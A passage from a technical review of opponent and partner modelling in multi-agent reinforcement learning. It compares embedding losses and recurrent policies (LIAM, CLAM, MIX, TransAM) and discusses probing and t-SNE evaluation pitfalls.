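Predicting rewards also doesn't quite satisfy Pynadath and Marsella's second rule. Suppose Dan bluffs as rarely as Ann but calls with a queen 90 per cent of the time instead of 60. The same strategy is best against both, but it wins 0.083 chips per hand from Dan and only 0.033 from Ann. A reward encoder would separate them, while the second rule would merge them because the ego agent has no reason to play differently against them. What Wang and colleagues call the best-response value, the most that any player could win against an agent, has the same problem because it doesn't specify which strategy wins that amount. A target that followed the rule exactly would compare the returns of the ego agent's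 possible responses. MIX's gate comes closer to this because it learns from the policy's loss, but it can only choose among the information the four encoders have kept.

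## Doing without a separate embedding

A simpler design has no encoder, decoder or extra loss. The ego policy is a recurrent network that reads the ego agent's observations and past actions, and it is trained only on the ego agent's rewards. If it plays against enough different agents, its hidden state, the memory it carries from step to step, may come to encode which agent it is facing. The attraction is that training doesn't favour separating agents who call for the same counter-strategy, such as the poker players Ann and Dan. A reward encoder separates them because they lose different amounts, whereas the policy's loss rewards only better actions.

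### The case for memory and reward alone

The ego agent can treat the index $k$ of the policy it faces as one more hidden part of the environment. After each step, Bayes' rule updates the probability $b(k)$ of each policy:

$$b_{t+1}(k) \;\propto\; b_t(k)\; P\big(o_{t+1} \mid \tau_t, a_t, k\big)$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the ego agent's record up to step $t$, and $P$ is the probability of the next observation if the other agent follows policy $k$. To play optimally, the ego agent needs only the joint probabilities of the other agent's policy and the environment's current state, given this record. A recurrent network takes the same record as input, so it can learn to compute whatever part of these probabilities affects its choice of action. In the rock-paper-scissors example, remembering one bit raises the average return from 5 to 9.5, so training on reward alone favours storing it.

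During play, the encoders in LIAM, CLAM and MIX read only the ego agent's own history, which an ordinary recurrent policy can also read. Each encoder and its policy therefore form a single policy with memory, whose parts were trained on different losses. A large enough recurrent policy could behave the same way, so the separate loss can help only by making that behaviour easier to learn.

If the memory is trained only on reward, it may well fail to store the opponent's first move. Remembering the move brings no reward until the policy reacts to it, and the policy can't learn to react until the memory holds it. A prediction loss trains the memory from the start, even before the policy uses it.

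### The link to meta-reinforcement learning

Papoudakis and colleagues point out that each policy in the population defines a different task for the ego agent. Adapting to opponents is therefore a form of meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on many tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. RL² (2016) does this with a recurrent network whose weights are learned slowly over many tasks. Within a task, the weights stay fixed and the network learns quickly by updating its hidden state as it receives observations, actions and rewards. The hidden state also carries over between episodes of the same task, which in this setting would be successive games against one opponent.

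A recurrent policy sometimes needs rewards as input. In LILI's game with the invisible target, rewards were the only evidence of where the target was, so a recurrent policy without them could not have found it.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates fast learning of this kind in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Two players play 100 rounds, each choosing to cooperate or defect every round. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1 point and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. Five random probabilities define each opponent, one for cooperating in the first round and one for cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The ego agent does best by defecting against an opponent that always cooperates, and by cooperating until near the end against one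 that copies the ego agent's last move.

The ego agent was a recurrent network with 128 memory units, and it received no label for its opponent. It learned to find the best response within the episode. One version also learned to predict observations, actions and rewards, but a version trained only with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, adapted too. Its policy and critic shared one memory. Since the critic predicts returns, its loss would favour separating Ann from Dan after all.

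An agent that infers its opponent during play can be exploited. When Weis and colleagues froze the trained agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to exploit its adaptation and took the larger share of the points. An embedding that updates during the episode would presumably have the same weakness.

### Looking for the partner in the hidden state

Weis and colleagues inferred what their agent had learned from its behaviour. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained an Overcooked agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another standard algorithm, on rewards for making soup, and also examined its hidden state. They trained linear probes to predict from the hidden state how fast the agent's partner prepared ingredients and how fast it served. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but they became more accurate as the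 episode went on.

They repeated this with two other recurrent agents, one trained with a single partner and one trained with the full range of partners but unable to assign them tasks. The probes worked best on the agent that had both varied partners and control over their tasks, and worst on the agent without control. This fits the argument from reward, because an agent that can't assign tasks gains less from knowing its partner's speeds. Similarly, when the ego agent worked faster than in the main experiment, it settled on a policy that ignored the partner's abilities.

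The agent trained with a single partner had no reason to learn about differences in speed, yet the probes recovered more from its memory than from that of the agent without control. A slow partner leaves traces, such as a pot that stays empty, and a network that keeps track of the kitchen will record them. Successful probing therefore doesn't show that the agent has learned to model its partner, and probes trained on random numbers can't rule out the simpler explanation that it only tracks the kitchen.

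*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) uses a better control, comparing probes of a language model's hidden states with a linear predictor trained directly on the observable features of the game. The probe predicted the opponent's type well, while the linear predictor did no better than chance. For the opponent's strategy, the linear predictor did nearly as well as the probe, so finding the strategy in the hidden states is weak evidence that the model had inferred it.

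The behaviour of the Overcooked agents is stronger evidence. The agent that trained with varied partners assigned each one more often to the task that partner was faster at. In another experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues replaced the partner halfway through the episode with one with the opposite strengths. The ego agent changed the assignments, and soup production recovered.

They also trained "blind" agents that perceived only their own position, orientation and what they were holding. With new partners, a recurrent agent trained with varied partners made 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for a recurrent agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for a network without memory. Varied training partners helped, but the recurrent agent trained with one partner still achieved more than half of the best agent's gain over the network without memory. Memory has many uses besides modelling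 a partner, especially for an agent that can't see the kitchen.

### LIAM against a recurrent policy

Mon-Williams and colleagues did not compare their agent with one that had a separately trained embedding, but the LIAM paper makes this comparison. Its baseline, NAM (No Agent Model), is a recurrent policy that takes the ego agent's observations and actions as input. It resembles RL², except that its memory resets each episode and its input excludes rewards. Papoudakis and colleagues trained both LIAM and NAM with A2C, five times each per game, against ten fixed policies. Training lasted 40 million steps in double speaker-listener and 10 million in each of the other two games.

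They also trained a reference agent that could read the modelled agent's trajectory during play. The returns measure different things in each game:

- **Double speaker-listener:** how close both agents stay to their landmarks.
- **Level-based foraging:** the ego agent's share of the food.
- **Predator-prey:** how often a single predator catches the ego agent, minus how often several do.

In all three, LIAM's returns were closer to the reference agent's than to NAM's. Papoudakis and colleagues plot these returns as learning curves and don't give the gaps as numbers.

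LIAM and NAM both have a memory, so memory can't explain LIAM's lead, but only LIAM learns from the modelled agent's observations and actions during training. These data seem to matter more than having an extra loss. LIAM also beat VariBad, a meta-learning method whose recurrent encoder learns to predict the ego agent's own observations and rewards, and the LIAM variant without the modelled agent's data did worst in the ablation.

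However, the other agents' trajectories could help even without an embedding loss. Many multi-agent methods give all agents' trajectories to the critic, which the ego agent needs only during training. Papoudakis and colleagues did not test a version of NAM with such a critic, which would show whether reconstruction adds anything beyond access to the data.

*JaxAHT* (2026), a newer benchmark from researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and Google, is less favourable to LIAM. The researchers trained PPO, LIAM and MeLIBA for the same number of steps, trying up to 140 settings for each method on each task, and then tested the agents with partners they had not met. One of the games was a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own.

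| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Foraging, on two grid sizes | All three similar, PPO slightly ahead |
| Mini Hanabi | PPO well ahead of LIAM and MeLIBA |
| Overcooked, Cramped Room | MeLIBA well ahead, then LIAM, then PPO |
| Overcooked, Coordination Ring | MeLIBA well ahead of LIAM and PPO |

To explain why there was no benefit in foraging and Hanabi, *JaxAHT* cites Mon-Williams and colleagues and argues that a recurrent PPO agent already models its partners when the task requires it, and that an extra loss may then interfere with maximising the return. LIAM's poor result in Hanabi may also come from its original design, in which the policy's only memory is the embedding. The embedding keeps what helps to reconstruct the partner, whereas a recurrent policy can remember anything that raises its return.

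The researchers attribute the Overcooked results to roles, since the ego agent must respond very differently to a partner that fetches onions than to one that delivers dishes. However, Mon-Williams and colleagues found information about the partner in the memory of a recurrent agent playing Overcooked. Evidently, an agent trained on reward alone can learn something about its partner, but a dedicated model still does better.

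### Gains over agents without memory

Other papers compare their embeddings with an agent that has no memory. In the rock-paper-scissors example, an embedding of the current episode could raise such an agent's return by 90 per cent, but a recurrent policy could gain as much without an embedding loss.

Ma and colleagues report that CLAM improves on reinforcement learning without agent modelling by at least 28 per cent. Their baseline is plain PPO acting on the current observation, whereas CLAM's encoder reads the whole episode so far. On two maps of the combat game StarCraft, CLAM won about three times as often as this baseline. The contrastive loss may explain some of the improvement, but these comparisons can't isolate its effect because the baseline has no memory. They also compare CLAM with LIAM, which has a memory, but that comparison is between two embedding methods.

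The baseline for MIX is feed-forward PPO, which also has no memory. In Kuhn poker, an episode contains 33 to 50 hands, and the agents see the current hand and the card their opponent held in the previous one. Without memory, the baseline can't estimate how often its opponent bluffs.

Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues ran further controls, including feed-forward PPO with MIX's four prediction targets as extra losses and the variant with a single recurrent encoder. In predator-prey, both controls did better than plain PPO when distant predators were hidden, but not when the ego agent could see all the predators. MIX stayed ahead in both cases. They conclude that memory alone doesn't explain MIX's advantage, since the single-encoder variant also has memory.

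But that variant's encoder learned from the prediction losses, and Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues did not include a recurrent policy trained by reward alone, so their results don't show what such a policy would have achieved. They did test the effect of network size. MIX stayed ahead of the other opponent-modelling methods when they enlarged those methods' encoders in one setting and when they shrank MIX's encoder in another.

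### When opponent modelling pays off

Petran and Edelkamp asked what an opponent model contributes when the ego agent sees only part of the map. Two agents compete for food on an 11-by-11 grid, and each sees up to two cells away in thick fog or five in thin fog. The baseline agent uses a Q-network, which estimates the value of each action. The other agent uses the same Q-network plus a map of the opponent's likely destination, which a transformer computes from up to 50 past observations.

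Some of the benefit came from more reliable training. When the Q-networks learned from one-step targets on the map with scattered food, the baseline agent ended all three runs in thin fog with less than half of an equal share of the food. The agent with the opponent model never failed this badly.

To test whether the agent used the predictions during play, Petran and Edelkamp replaced them with zeros after training. With three-step targets, where training went well, the number of items the agent collected per game in thick fog fell from 3.33 to 2.23, below the baseline's 2.69. In thin fog it fell only from 3.50 to 3.02. The agent therefore relied more on predictions when it could see less. With one-step targets, the agent kept more than half of its lead over the baseline in thin fog, so the opponent model had also helped it learn a better policy. The zeros are an unusual input and may have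 disrupted the network, so these drops could overstate the value of the information in the predictions.

A simple form of memory removed much of the opponent model's advantage. Petran and Edelkamp gave both agents a belief map, a running estimate of where the food and the opponent were. In thin fog, the opponent model's lead on the scattered map shrank from 0.96 items to 0.04. About 60 per cent of that change came from the baseline agent doing better, and the rest from the agent with the opponent model doing worse. In thick fog, the lead shrank only from 0.90 to 0.60.

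In the preliminary runs, the Q-network ignored an untrained opponent model. A recurrent policy may likewise learn to act without its memory if the memory holds nothing useful early on, although the agents of Weis and of Mon-Williams evidently overcame this difficulty. The remedy for the Q-network, pre-training the opponent model on games between scripted agents, made the comparison with the baseline less even. The baseline had no access to those games, which included a type of opponent that the ego agent met only in the final tests. Petran and Edelkamp acknowledge that they can't tell whether training became more stable because the model predicted the opponent's goal or because it supplied a processed history.

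### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison isolates the effect of an embedding loss only if the agent trained without the loss has an equally long memory, the same number of parameters and the same data about the modelled agent. None of the four main comparisons clearly meets all three conditions.

| Method | Equal memory in the baseline? | Equal size? | Equal data about the modelled agent? |
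|---|---|---|---|
| LIAM | Yes | Not stated | No |
| CLAM | No | No, the encoder is extra | Yes, neither uses the modelled agent's own record |
| MIX | No | No, the encoders are extra | No |
| Petran and Edelkamp's opponent model | Only partly, through the belief map | Only the Q-networks match | No |

One could test whether learning to reconstruct another agent's behaviour helps a recurrent policy by training the same policy twice. In both runs, the critic would receive the modelled agent's observations and actions during training. In the first run, a small decoder would also reconstruct them from the policy's hidden state, and its loss would train the policy's memory alongside the reward. In the second, a decoder of the same size would instead predict something unrelated to the modelled agent, such as the ego agent's own last action. If both runs were tuned equally, the difference in returns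 would measure what learning to reconstruct the other agent contributes beyond memory, reward and access to the data.

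## Which training loss gives the better results

In 2021, Papoudakis and colleagues found that a reconstruction loss led to higher returns than a contrastive loss. Ma and colleagues later found that a contrastive method beat LIAM, the reconstruction method from the 2021 paper. Findings on hybrid losses also conflict. Several of these comparisons changed the encoder or the training data along with the loss, so it isn't clear what caused the better results.

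### Clustering in RoboSumo and ParticleWorld

The earliest comparison, by Grover and colleagues in 2018, is still one of the best controlled. They trained the same averaging encoder on the same recordings with either the imitation loss, the triplet loss or the hybrid of the two.

The RoboSumo recordings came from 25 four-legged wrestlers. Some had learned by wrestling against themselves and others in pairs. Every wrestler met every other one ten times, for a total of 3,000 matches, and a match that reached 500 steps counted as a draw.

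ParticleWorld is a cooperative game for a speaker and a listener. The speaker sees the colour of one of three landmarks and sends the listener seven-bit messages. The listener has up to 25 steps to reach that landmark, and both agents lose reward in proportion to how far away it ends up. Grover and colleagues created 28 different speakers by blocking one or two of the seven message bits for each (7 + 21 = 28). They also trained 28 listeners, each with only two speakers, so the listeners learned different codes. They trained the encoder to represent the listeners, using 1,000 recorded episodes for each pair that had trained together.

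Grover and colleagues measured how well the embeddings separate agents with the intra-inter cluster ratio. If agent $i$ has $n_i$ test episodes with embeddings $z^{(i)}_1, \dots, z^{(i)}_{n_i}$, and there are $n$ agents, then

$$\text{IICR} = \frac{\dfrac{1}{n}\displaystyle\sum_{i} \frac{1}{n_i^2}\sum_{a,b} \big\|z^{(i)}_a - z^{(i)}_b\big\|}{\dfrac{1}{n(n-1)}\displaystyle\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{n_i n_j}\sum_{a,b} \big\|z^{(i)}_a - z^{(j)}_b\big\|}.$$

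The ratio divides the distances between embeddings of the same agent by the distances between embeddings of different agents. Doubling the length of every embedding doesn't change the ratio, although it can lower the triplet loss. An encoder that ignored the agent would score slightly below 1, because the numerator includes the distance from each embedding to itself, which is zero. It would score 0.975 with 40 episodes per agent, as in the RoboSumo test on new wrestlers.

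A low ratio doesn't guarantee that the encoder can tell all the agents apart. Suppose the embeddings of four out of five agents overlap completely, with an average distance of 1 between any two embeddings. The fifth agent's embeddings have the same spread but lie 10 away from the rest. Of the ten pairs of agents, six are 1 apart and four are 10 apart, so the average distance between agents is 4.6 and the ratio is 1/4.6, or about 0.22. That is about as good as the best RoboSumo results, which also came from a test with five new agents.

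| Loss | RoboSumo, known agents | RoboSumo, new agents | ParticleWorld, known agents | ParticleWorld, new agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Triplet | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Hybrid | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.85 |

The known-agent columns measure weak generalisation, because those agents played in new pairings, and the new-agent columns measure strong generalisation. Imitation gave better results than the triplet loss in RoboSumo and worse results in ParticleWorld, with both known and new agents.

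Grover and colleagues don't explain the reversal. One possible reason is that good listeners all walk to the same landmark, choosing among five actions at each step, so knowing which listener is playing may not help much in predicting its next move. Wrestlers have more freedom in how they move, so their individual habits can differ more.

The gaps between losses are also small, and the paper gives no margins of error. In RoboSumo, imitation and the hybrid both scored slightly better on new wrestlers than on known ones, which suggests that differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little. The ParticleWorld ratios for known listeners may overstate the quality of the embeddings. Each listener had only two speakers, and removing one from the training data left a single speaker for the test, so an encoder could have grouped episodes by the speaker's messages instead of the listener's behaviour.

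Grover and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the outcome of a match (win, loss or draw) from the two wrestlers' embeddings.

| Loss | Accuracy, known wrestlers | Accuracy, new wrestlers |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 71% | 60% |
| Triplet | 67% | 56% |
| Hybrid | 73% | 56% |

For new wrestlers, the hybrid loss had the best cluster ratio but predicted results no better than the triplet loss did, so better clustering didn't always make the embeddings more useful.

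The choice of loss barely affected how well an ego agent performed with its training population. In RoboSumo, every ego agent won nearly all its matches against its five training opponents, even without an embedding. In ParticleWorld, a speaker without an embedding earned −11.66 with its training listeners, and speakers with embeddings earned between −11.68 and −11.77. Differences appeared only with agents held out of training, where the hybrid loss did best.

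In 2020, Papoudakis and Albrecht tested adding the triplet loss to their variational autoencoder. They report that it had a significant effect on returns in two speaker-listener games. LIAM, which the same two researchers published a year later, does not use a triplet loss.

### LIAM against CARL and a policy classifier

In 2021, Papoudakis and colleagues compared LIAM with CARL, which uses a contrastive loss, and CBAM, which classifies the partner's policy. As in their comparison with a recurrent policy, they used three games, ten fixed policies in each game and five training runs per method. All three encoders were recurrent networks that read only the ego agent's record.

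The populations varied in how they were built:

- In double speaker-listener, the researchers wrote the messages by hand and trained the movement.
- In foraging, four partners followed simple rules, such as walking to the closest food, and reinforcement learning produced the other six.
- In predator-prey, each of the ten policies was a random combination of three predators, some scripted and some trained.

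LIAM earned higher returns than CARL in all three games, and in some cases it nearly matched the reference agent with full information. Papoudakis and colleagues attribute CARL's lower returns to its use of the partner's position as a shortcut. The classifier came close to LIAM only in double speaker-listener, where the partners were easy to identify because their messages differed. It also beat CARL in that game, although CARL had the partners' trajectories during training and the classifier had only their labels.

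LIAM and CARL had the same data and the same type of encoder, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of their losses. The training setup may still have put CARL at a disadvantage. Papoudakis and colleagues ran ten games in parallel and updated the networks on that batch. If CARL took its negatives from the same ten games, its encoder only had to identify the right record out of ten. The loss would start at about $\ln 10 = 2.3$ nats and reach zero once the encoder could do this reliably, leaving no training signal for it to record more. A larger batch would include more partners in similar positions, which would make it harder to identify the right record from limited information.

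Tuning could also affect the results. The researchers searched over learning rates, layer sizes and the weight on exploration, mostly in double speaker-listener, and reused the chosen settings in the other games. They showed that LIAM performs nearly as well as its best configuration with most combinations of its two learning rates. They don't list CARL's temperature among the settings they searched, although it determines how much the loss concentrates on the hardest negatives.

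Later results support ranking LIAM above CARL, but they don't show that LIAM is better in general. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues again found that LIAM did better than CARL. In 2026, Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues reran LIAM in a predator-prey game built from LIAM's own published code. MIX mostly beat LIAM in that game, and the two tied for the best results in Kuhn poker.

### CLAM against LIAM

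Ma and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) tested CLAM in foraging, predator-prey and two StarCraft maps, with ten policies and five training runs in each. In StarCraft, the modelled agent is a team member that follows a hostile strategy, and its teammates have to recognise it and still win.

CLAM earned the highest returns in all four settings. LIAM came second on average, followed by a method based on the encoder of Grover and colleagues, and then PPO without agent modelling. CLAM's lead over plain PPO was at least 28 per cent, but its lead over LIAM is hard to state exactly because the paper shows the returns as curves.

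This result is impressive because CLAM trains on the ego agent's observations alone, while LIAM also trains on the modelled agents' observations and actions. But the methods also differ in their encoders. CLAM uses a transformer with attention pooling, while LIAM uses a recurrent network. Ma and colleagues credit both the attention mechanism and the masking in the contrastive loss.

Their ablations suggest that the encoder matters a good deal. They replaced the attention pooling with a plain average, then with learned weights that don't adapt to the episode, and separately removed the masking. The full version earned the highest returns in all four settings, and the version with the plain average did worse than the one with learned weights. The cluster ratios in predator-prey show a similar pattern:

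| Version of CLAM | After 10 steps | After 30 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| No masking | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Learned weights instead of attention pooling | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Average instead of attention pooling | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

After 50 steps, replacing attention pooling with an average raised the ratio by 0.08, and removing the masking raised it by 0.05. Changing only the encoder's last stage therefore affected clustering at least as much as changing how the loss builds its pairs.

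All four versions kept the contrastive loss. Ma and colleagues did not train CLAM's encoder to reconstruct behaviour, nor did they train LIAM's encoder with CLAM's loss. They compared the ablated versions only with full CLAM. Their results are good evidence for CLAM as a whole, but they don't show how much of its lead comes from the loss.

### TransAM against five alternatives

Wallace and colleagues made the broadest comparison in 2025. They trained each method five times in predator-prey, cooperative navigation, foraging and a cramped Overcooked kitchen. Two of the methods, TransAM and LIAM, reconstruct the other agents' observations and actions. The alternatives included a recurrent encoder trained by conditional imitation, a transformer trained with the loss of Jing and colleagues (which adds InfoNCE to conditional imitation), and CARL. The comparison also included an agent with no model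 of the others and an "oracle" that received their observations and actions.

| Method | Returns |
|---|---|
| TransAM | Equal to or above the oracle in all four games |
| LIAM | Similar to TransAM |
| Conditional imitation | High in navigation and Overcooked, low in predator-prey and foraging |
| CARL | Moderate |
| Loss of Jing and colleagues | Lowest in most games |

Other methods exceeded the oracle, so it isn't really an upper bound. The oracle received the other agents' current observations and actions directly, without an encoder trained to summarise them, so it had to learn from reward alone how to use that information. The reference agent in the LIAM paper had an encoder trained in the same way as LIAM's, which makes it a better guide to how much full information helps.

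The poor result for the combined loss is surprising, because Jing and colleagues found that it worked better than either of its parts. Conditional imitation did well in two games without InfoNCE, and TransAM did well with a transformer, so neither conditional imitation nor the transformer is enough to explain the failure. The InfoNCE term seems the more likely cause. It rewards the encoder for giving every episode with the same policy the same embedding, whatever the other agents are doing at the moment, and an ego agent that can't see them may need to know what they are doing.

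However, Wallace and colleagues had to adapt Jing and colleagues' method. The original encoder was trained on recorded games and read the opponent's trajectory, while the adapted one learns during live play and reads the ego agent's trajectory. Either change could have hurt a loss that worked in its original setting.

Wallace and colleagues also measured how accurately the decoders predicted the other agents' actions. LIAM was less accurate than most of the alternatives but earned significantly higher returns than conditional imitation and the combined loss. They interpret this as a trade-off between modelling others and maximising reward. Any such trade-off isn't strict, since TransAM predicted actions well in most games and also had the highest returns. In foraging, where its predictions were weaker, it had trouble outperforming the other methods.

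### Why the results conflict

| Comparison | Better result | Encoders | Same data about the modelled agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation and triplet loss (Grover and colleagues) | Depends on the game | Both averaging | Yes |
| LIAM and CARL (Papoudakis and colleagues) | LIAM | Both recurrent | Yes |
| LIAM and CLAM (Ma and colleagues) | CLAM | Recurrent and transformer | No, CLAM has less |
| TransAM and CARL (Wallace and colleagues) | TransAM | Transformer and recurrent | Yes |

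In these comparisons, transformers outperformed recurrent encoders whether the transformer's loss was contrastive or reconstructive. CLAM's advantage over LIAM and TransAM's advantage over CARL are therefore weak evidence about the losses, because the encoder may explain the results. The pattern doesn't prove that it does, especially as LIAM's recurrent encoder nearly matched TransAM. The poker study by Wang and colleagues has the same problem, because it compared a contrastive transformer, which was better at identifying agents, with an averaging encoder trained on the hybrid loss, which was better at predicting payoffs.

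Encoders trained with different contrastive losses can also learn very different things. CARL's pairs let the encoder rely on positions, while CLAM's mostly don't. We can therefore infer little about CLAM's loss from CARL's defeats, and a contrastive loss with better pairs might have beaten LIAM in 2021.

Even games with the same name can require different skills. In the predator-prey game of Papoudakis and colleagues, the prey scores only when a single predator catches it, so it has to predict which predators will arrive together. In the version of Ma and colleagues, the prey loses 10 points whenever it collides with a predator and gains 3 when predators collide with each other, so running away is a sensible default whoever the predators are.

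LIAM, CLAM, TransAM and MIX each did best overall in the paper that introduced it. Researchers know their own method best and usually spend more time tuning it. A new method that performs worse than an old one is also less likely to become a paper. The *JaxAHT* benchmark tuned all its methods and found no consistent advantage for LIAM over plain PPO.

Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues avoided several of these problems in their tests of individual encoders. The encoders had the same architecture, read the same input and served the same PPO agent, with 5 to 20 training runs per game. The best training target changed from game to game, and when the target was future rewards, InfoNCE gave better returns than squared error. Both the target and the form of the loss can therefore affect the results. Neither test included a loss that trains the encoder to distinguish between agents.

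### An experiment that would isolate the loss

A fair experiment would compare losses that use the same training data. Each row of this table pairs a predictive loss with a contrastive one:

| Data available in training | Predictive loss | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| The ego agent's record | Predict its next observation and reward | Match two windows from one episode, as in CLAM |
| Also the modelled agent's record | Reconstruct that agent's observations and actions, as in LIAM | Match the two agents' records, as in CARL |
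| Also labels showing which episodes share a policy | Predict actions in another episode with the same policy | Match two episodes with the same policy |

Papoudakis and colleagues compared the two losses that use both agents' records, and Grover and colleagues made a similar comparison with labelled episodes. None of the studies above compares CLAM's loss with a predictive loss that uses only the ego agent's record. CLAM and LIAM are in different rows because they use different data, so comparing them mixes the effects of the loss and the data.

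A comparison of losses should use the same encoder, inputs, embedding size and reinforcement learning algorithm for each loss. The policy's gradient should stop at the embedding, so that only the loss being tested trains the encoder. Researchers should then repeat the comparison with a second type of encoder. If contrastive losses did better than the others with a transformer but worse with a recurrent network, for instance, that would explain much of the current disagreement.

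Each method should get the same number of tuning trials, including trials for the temperature and batch size of the contrastive losses. The games should include one like double speaker-listener, where the other agent observes something the ego agent needs to know, and one where it doesn't. Otherwise the choice of game could favour reconstruction.

Five training runs per method are probably too few. If returns vary between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference in mean return between two methods has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/m}$, where $m$ is the number of runs per method. A difference of two standard errors is therefore about $1.26\sigma$ with five runs per method and $0.63\sigma$ with 20.

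Testing six losses with two encoders on four games, with 20 runs of each combination, would take 960 training runs. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues trained LIAM for 20 million steps in 3.43 hours on four processor cores. At that speed, the experiment would take about two weeks on ten four-core machines, plus time for tuning and any extra time the transformer needs.

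## What the embeddings capture

Returns show whether an embedding helped the ego agent, but not what information it held. Take the poker player Ann, who bluffs with 20 per cent of her jacks. An embedding of her play might capture:

- who she is, so that the ego agent can tell her from Dan;
- how she acts, such as her bluffing rate;
- the current situation, such as whether she holds a jack in this hand;
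- how to do well against her, which includes folding a queen when she bets.

If the ego agent already knows Ann, it needs only her name to look up her bluffing rate and the best strategy against her, but it can't look up her current card, which changes with every deal. An embedding that only tells players apart is of little use against a new player, because the agent has nothing to look up.

### Testing for information with a probe

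A probe is a small predictor that researchers train on frozen embeddings. If a linear classifier can identify the opponent from an embedding, the embedding contains information about the opponent's identity. But the probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the baselines used with language models. A common one is to train the same kind of probe on embeddings from an untrained network. Even random features preserve a lot of information about their input, so only the accuracy above this baseline reflects what the network has learned.

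A probe can also memorise its training examples. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang control for this by giving the probe a second task with random labels, which it can solve only by memorising. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. Linear probes tend to be more selective than complex ones.

Even a linear probe can memorise a small population of partners. Mon-Williams and colleagues probed their Overcooked agent's 128 memory units for the partner's speeds. In each kitchen they used 46 partners, with 16 episodes of each for training the probe and four for testing it, so every partner in the test data was also in the training data. A linear probe with 128 inputs can fit almost any labels for 46 partners, so it could have learned to identify each partner and output that partner's speeds. Testing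 the probe on new partners would show whether the memory represents speed itself.

A probe for a hidden part of the situation should do better than a predictor that uses only public information. *IRumAI* (2026) makes this comparison for an agent that plays Indian rummy. A linear probe on the agent's activations ranked the cards by how likely they were to be in the opponent's hand. Its top 13 cards included 47.2 per cent of that hand, compared with 37.3 per cent for card counting, which treats all unaccounted-for cards as equally likely. The agent had evidently inferred something about the hand from the opponent's draws and discards.

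| What the embedding may hold | What the probe predicts | A suitable comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Who the agent is | The index of its policy | The same probe on an untrained encoder |
| How it acts | Its next action, or a habit such as its bluffing rate | A predictor that reads only the current observation |
| The current situation | A hidden card, colour or position | A predictor that uses all public information |
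| How to do well against it | The payoff of each possible response | The response with the best average payoff |

A successful probe doesn't show that the ego policy uses the decoded information. Belinkov describes experiments in which probes recovered a property that was useless for the network's own task. As *Excess Separability* (2026) notes, a failed probe shows only that the property isn't linearly decodable at the point tested.

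### Why a clustered plot is weak evidence

Many papers show their embeddings as a two-dimensional plot with one colour per policy. The usual method, t-SNE, starts from the distances $d_{ij}$ between embeddings and computes how likely point $j$ is to be a neighbour of point $i$:

$$p_{j \mid i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The scale $\sigma_i$ adapts to the density of points around $i$. The method then arranges the points on the page so that they have similar neighbours.

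Adding the same constant to every squared distance between embeddings doesn't change a t-SNE plot, because the numerator and denominator of each probability t-SNE computes from those distances shrink by the same factor. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this to prove that strongly separated data and barely separated data can produce identical plots. Suppose embeddings of the same policy are 1 apart and embeddings of different policies are 3 apart, a ratio of 0.33. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the distances to 10.05 and 10.44, a ratio of 0.96, but the plot stays the same. In practice, an embedding with many numbers that vary randomly from episode to episode can have a similar effect, because those numbers add roughly the same amount to every squared distance.

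In Ma and colleagues' plot of CLAM's embeddings at the 25th step of predator-prey, points from the same policy cluster strongly. Yet the intra-inter cluster ratio around that step was still between 0.75 and 0.78, which is far from a clear separation. The plot shows which episodes are neighbours, but not how well the policies separate.

A t-SNE plot could also make an opponent unlike any other in the population look like a typical member of some group. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE can't show one point as far away from all the others, and in their experiments distant outliers often ended up inside ordinary clusters.

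### How LIAM's estimate of its own colour changes

In double speaker-listener, the ego agent can't see its own colour, which determines where it must go. LIAM's decoder reconstructs the partner's observation, which includes that colour, so its output shows what colour the embedding implies. Papoudakis and colleagues followed one episode in which the ego agent was red and its partner blue.

At step 0, the decoder gave red, green and blue values of about 0.3 each. A squared-error loss should produce these values when there is no evidence, because each colour is correct a third of the time and a guess of one third has the lowest average error. By step 7, the value for blue was closest to 1, and the ego agent had started to walk towards the blue landmark. It kept sending different messages and observing how the partner reacted. After the tenth exchange, the decoder gave red the highest value,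 and the ego agent turned towards the red landmark.

The colour is part of the situation, because the game draws it afresh in every episode whoever the partner is. But the ego agent has to know something about the partner's policy to work it out. Suppose one partner says "1" for red and "2" for blue, and another does the reverse. Hearing "1" leaves the two colours equally likely until the ego agent knows which partner it has. In the game, each of the ten partners combines one way of sending messages with one way of moving, so its reactions can help reveal which code it uses. A wrong guess about the partner could explain the wrong colour at step 7, but Papoudakis and colleagues did not test what the embedding implied about the partner's identity at that point.

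This mixture may also explain why episodes with the same partner form several clusters in Papoudakis and colleagues' t-SNE plot of LIAM's embeddings at step 20. They suggest that the clusters correspond to different colours and messages. Distance between these clusters would worsen a cluster ratio, even though the ego agent needs the colour and message information to choose a landmark.

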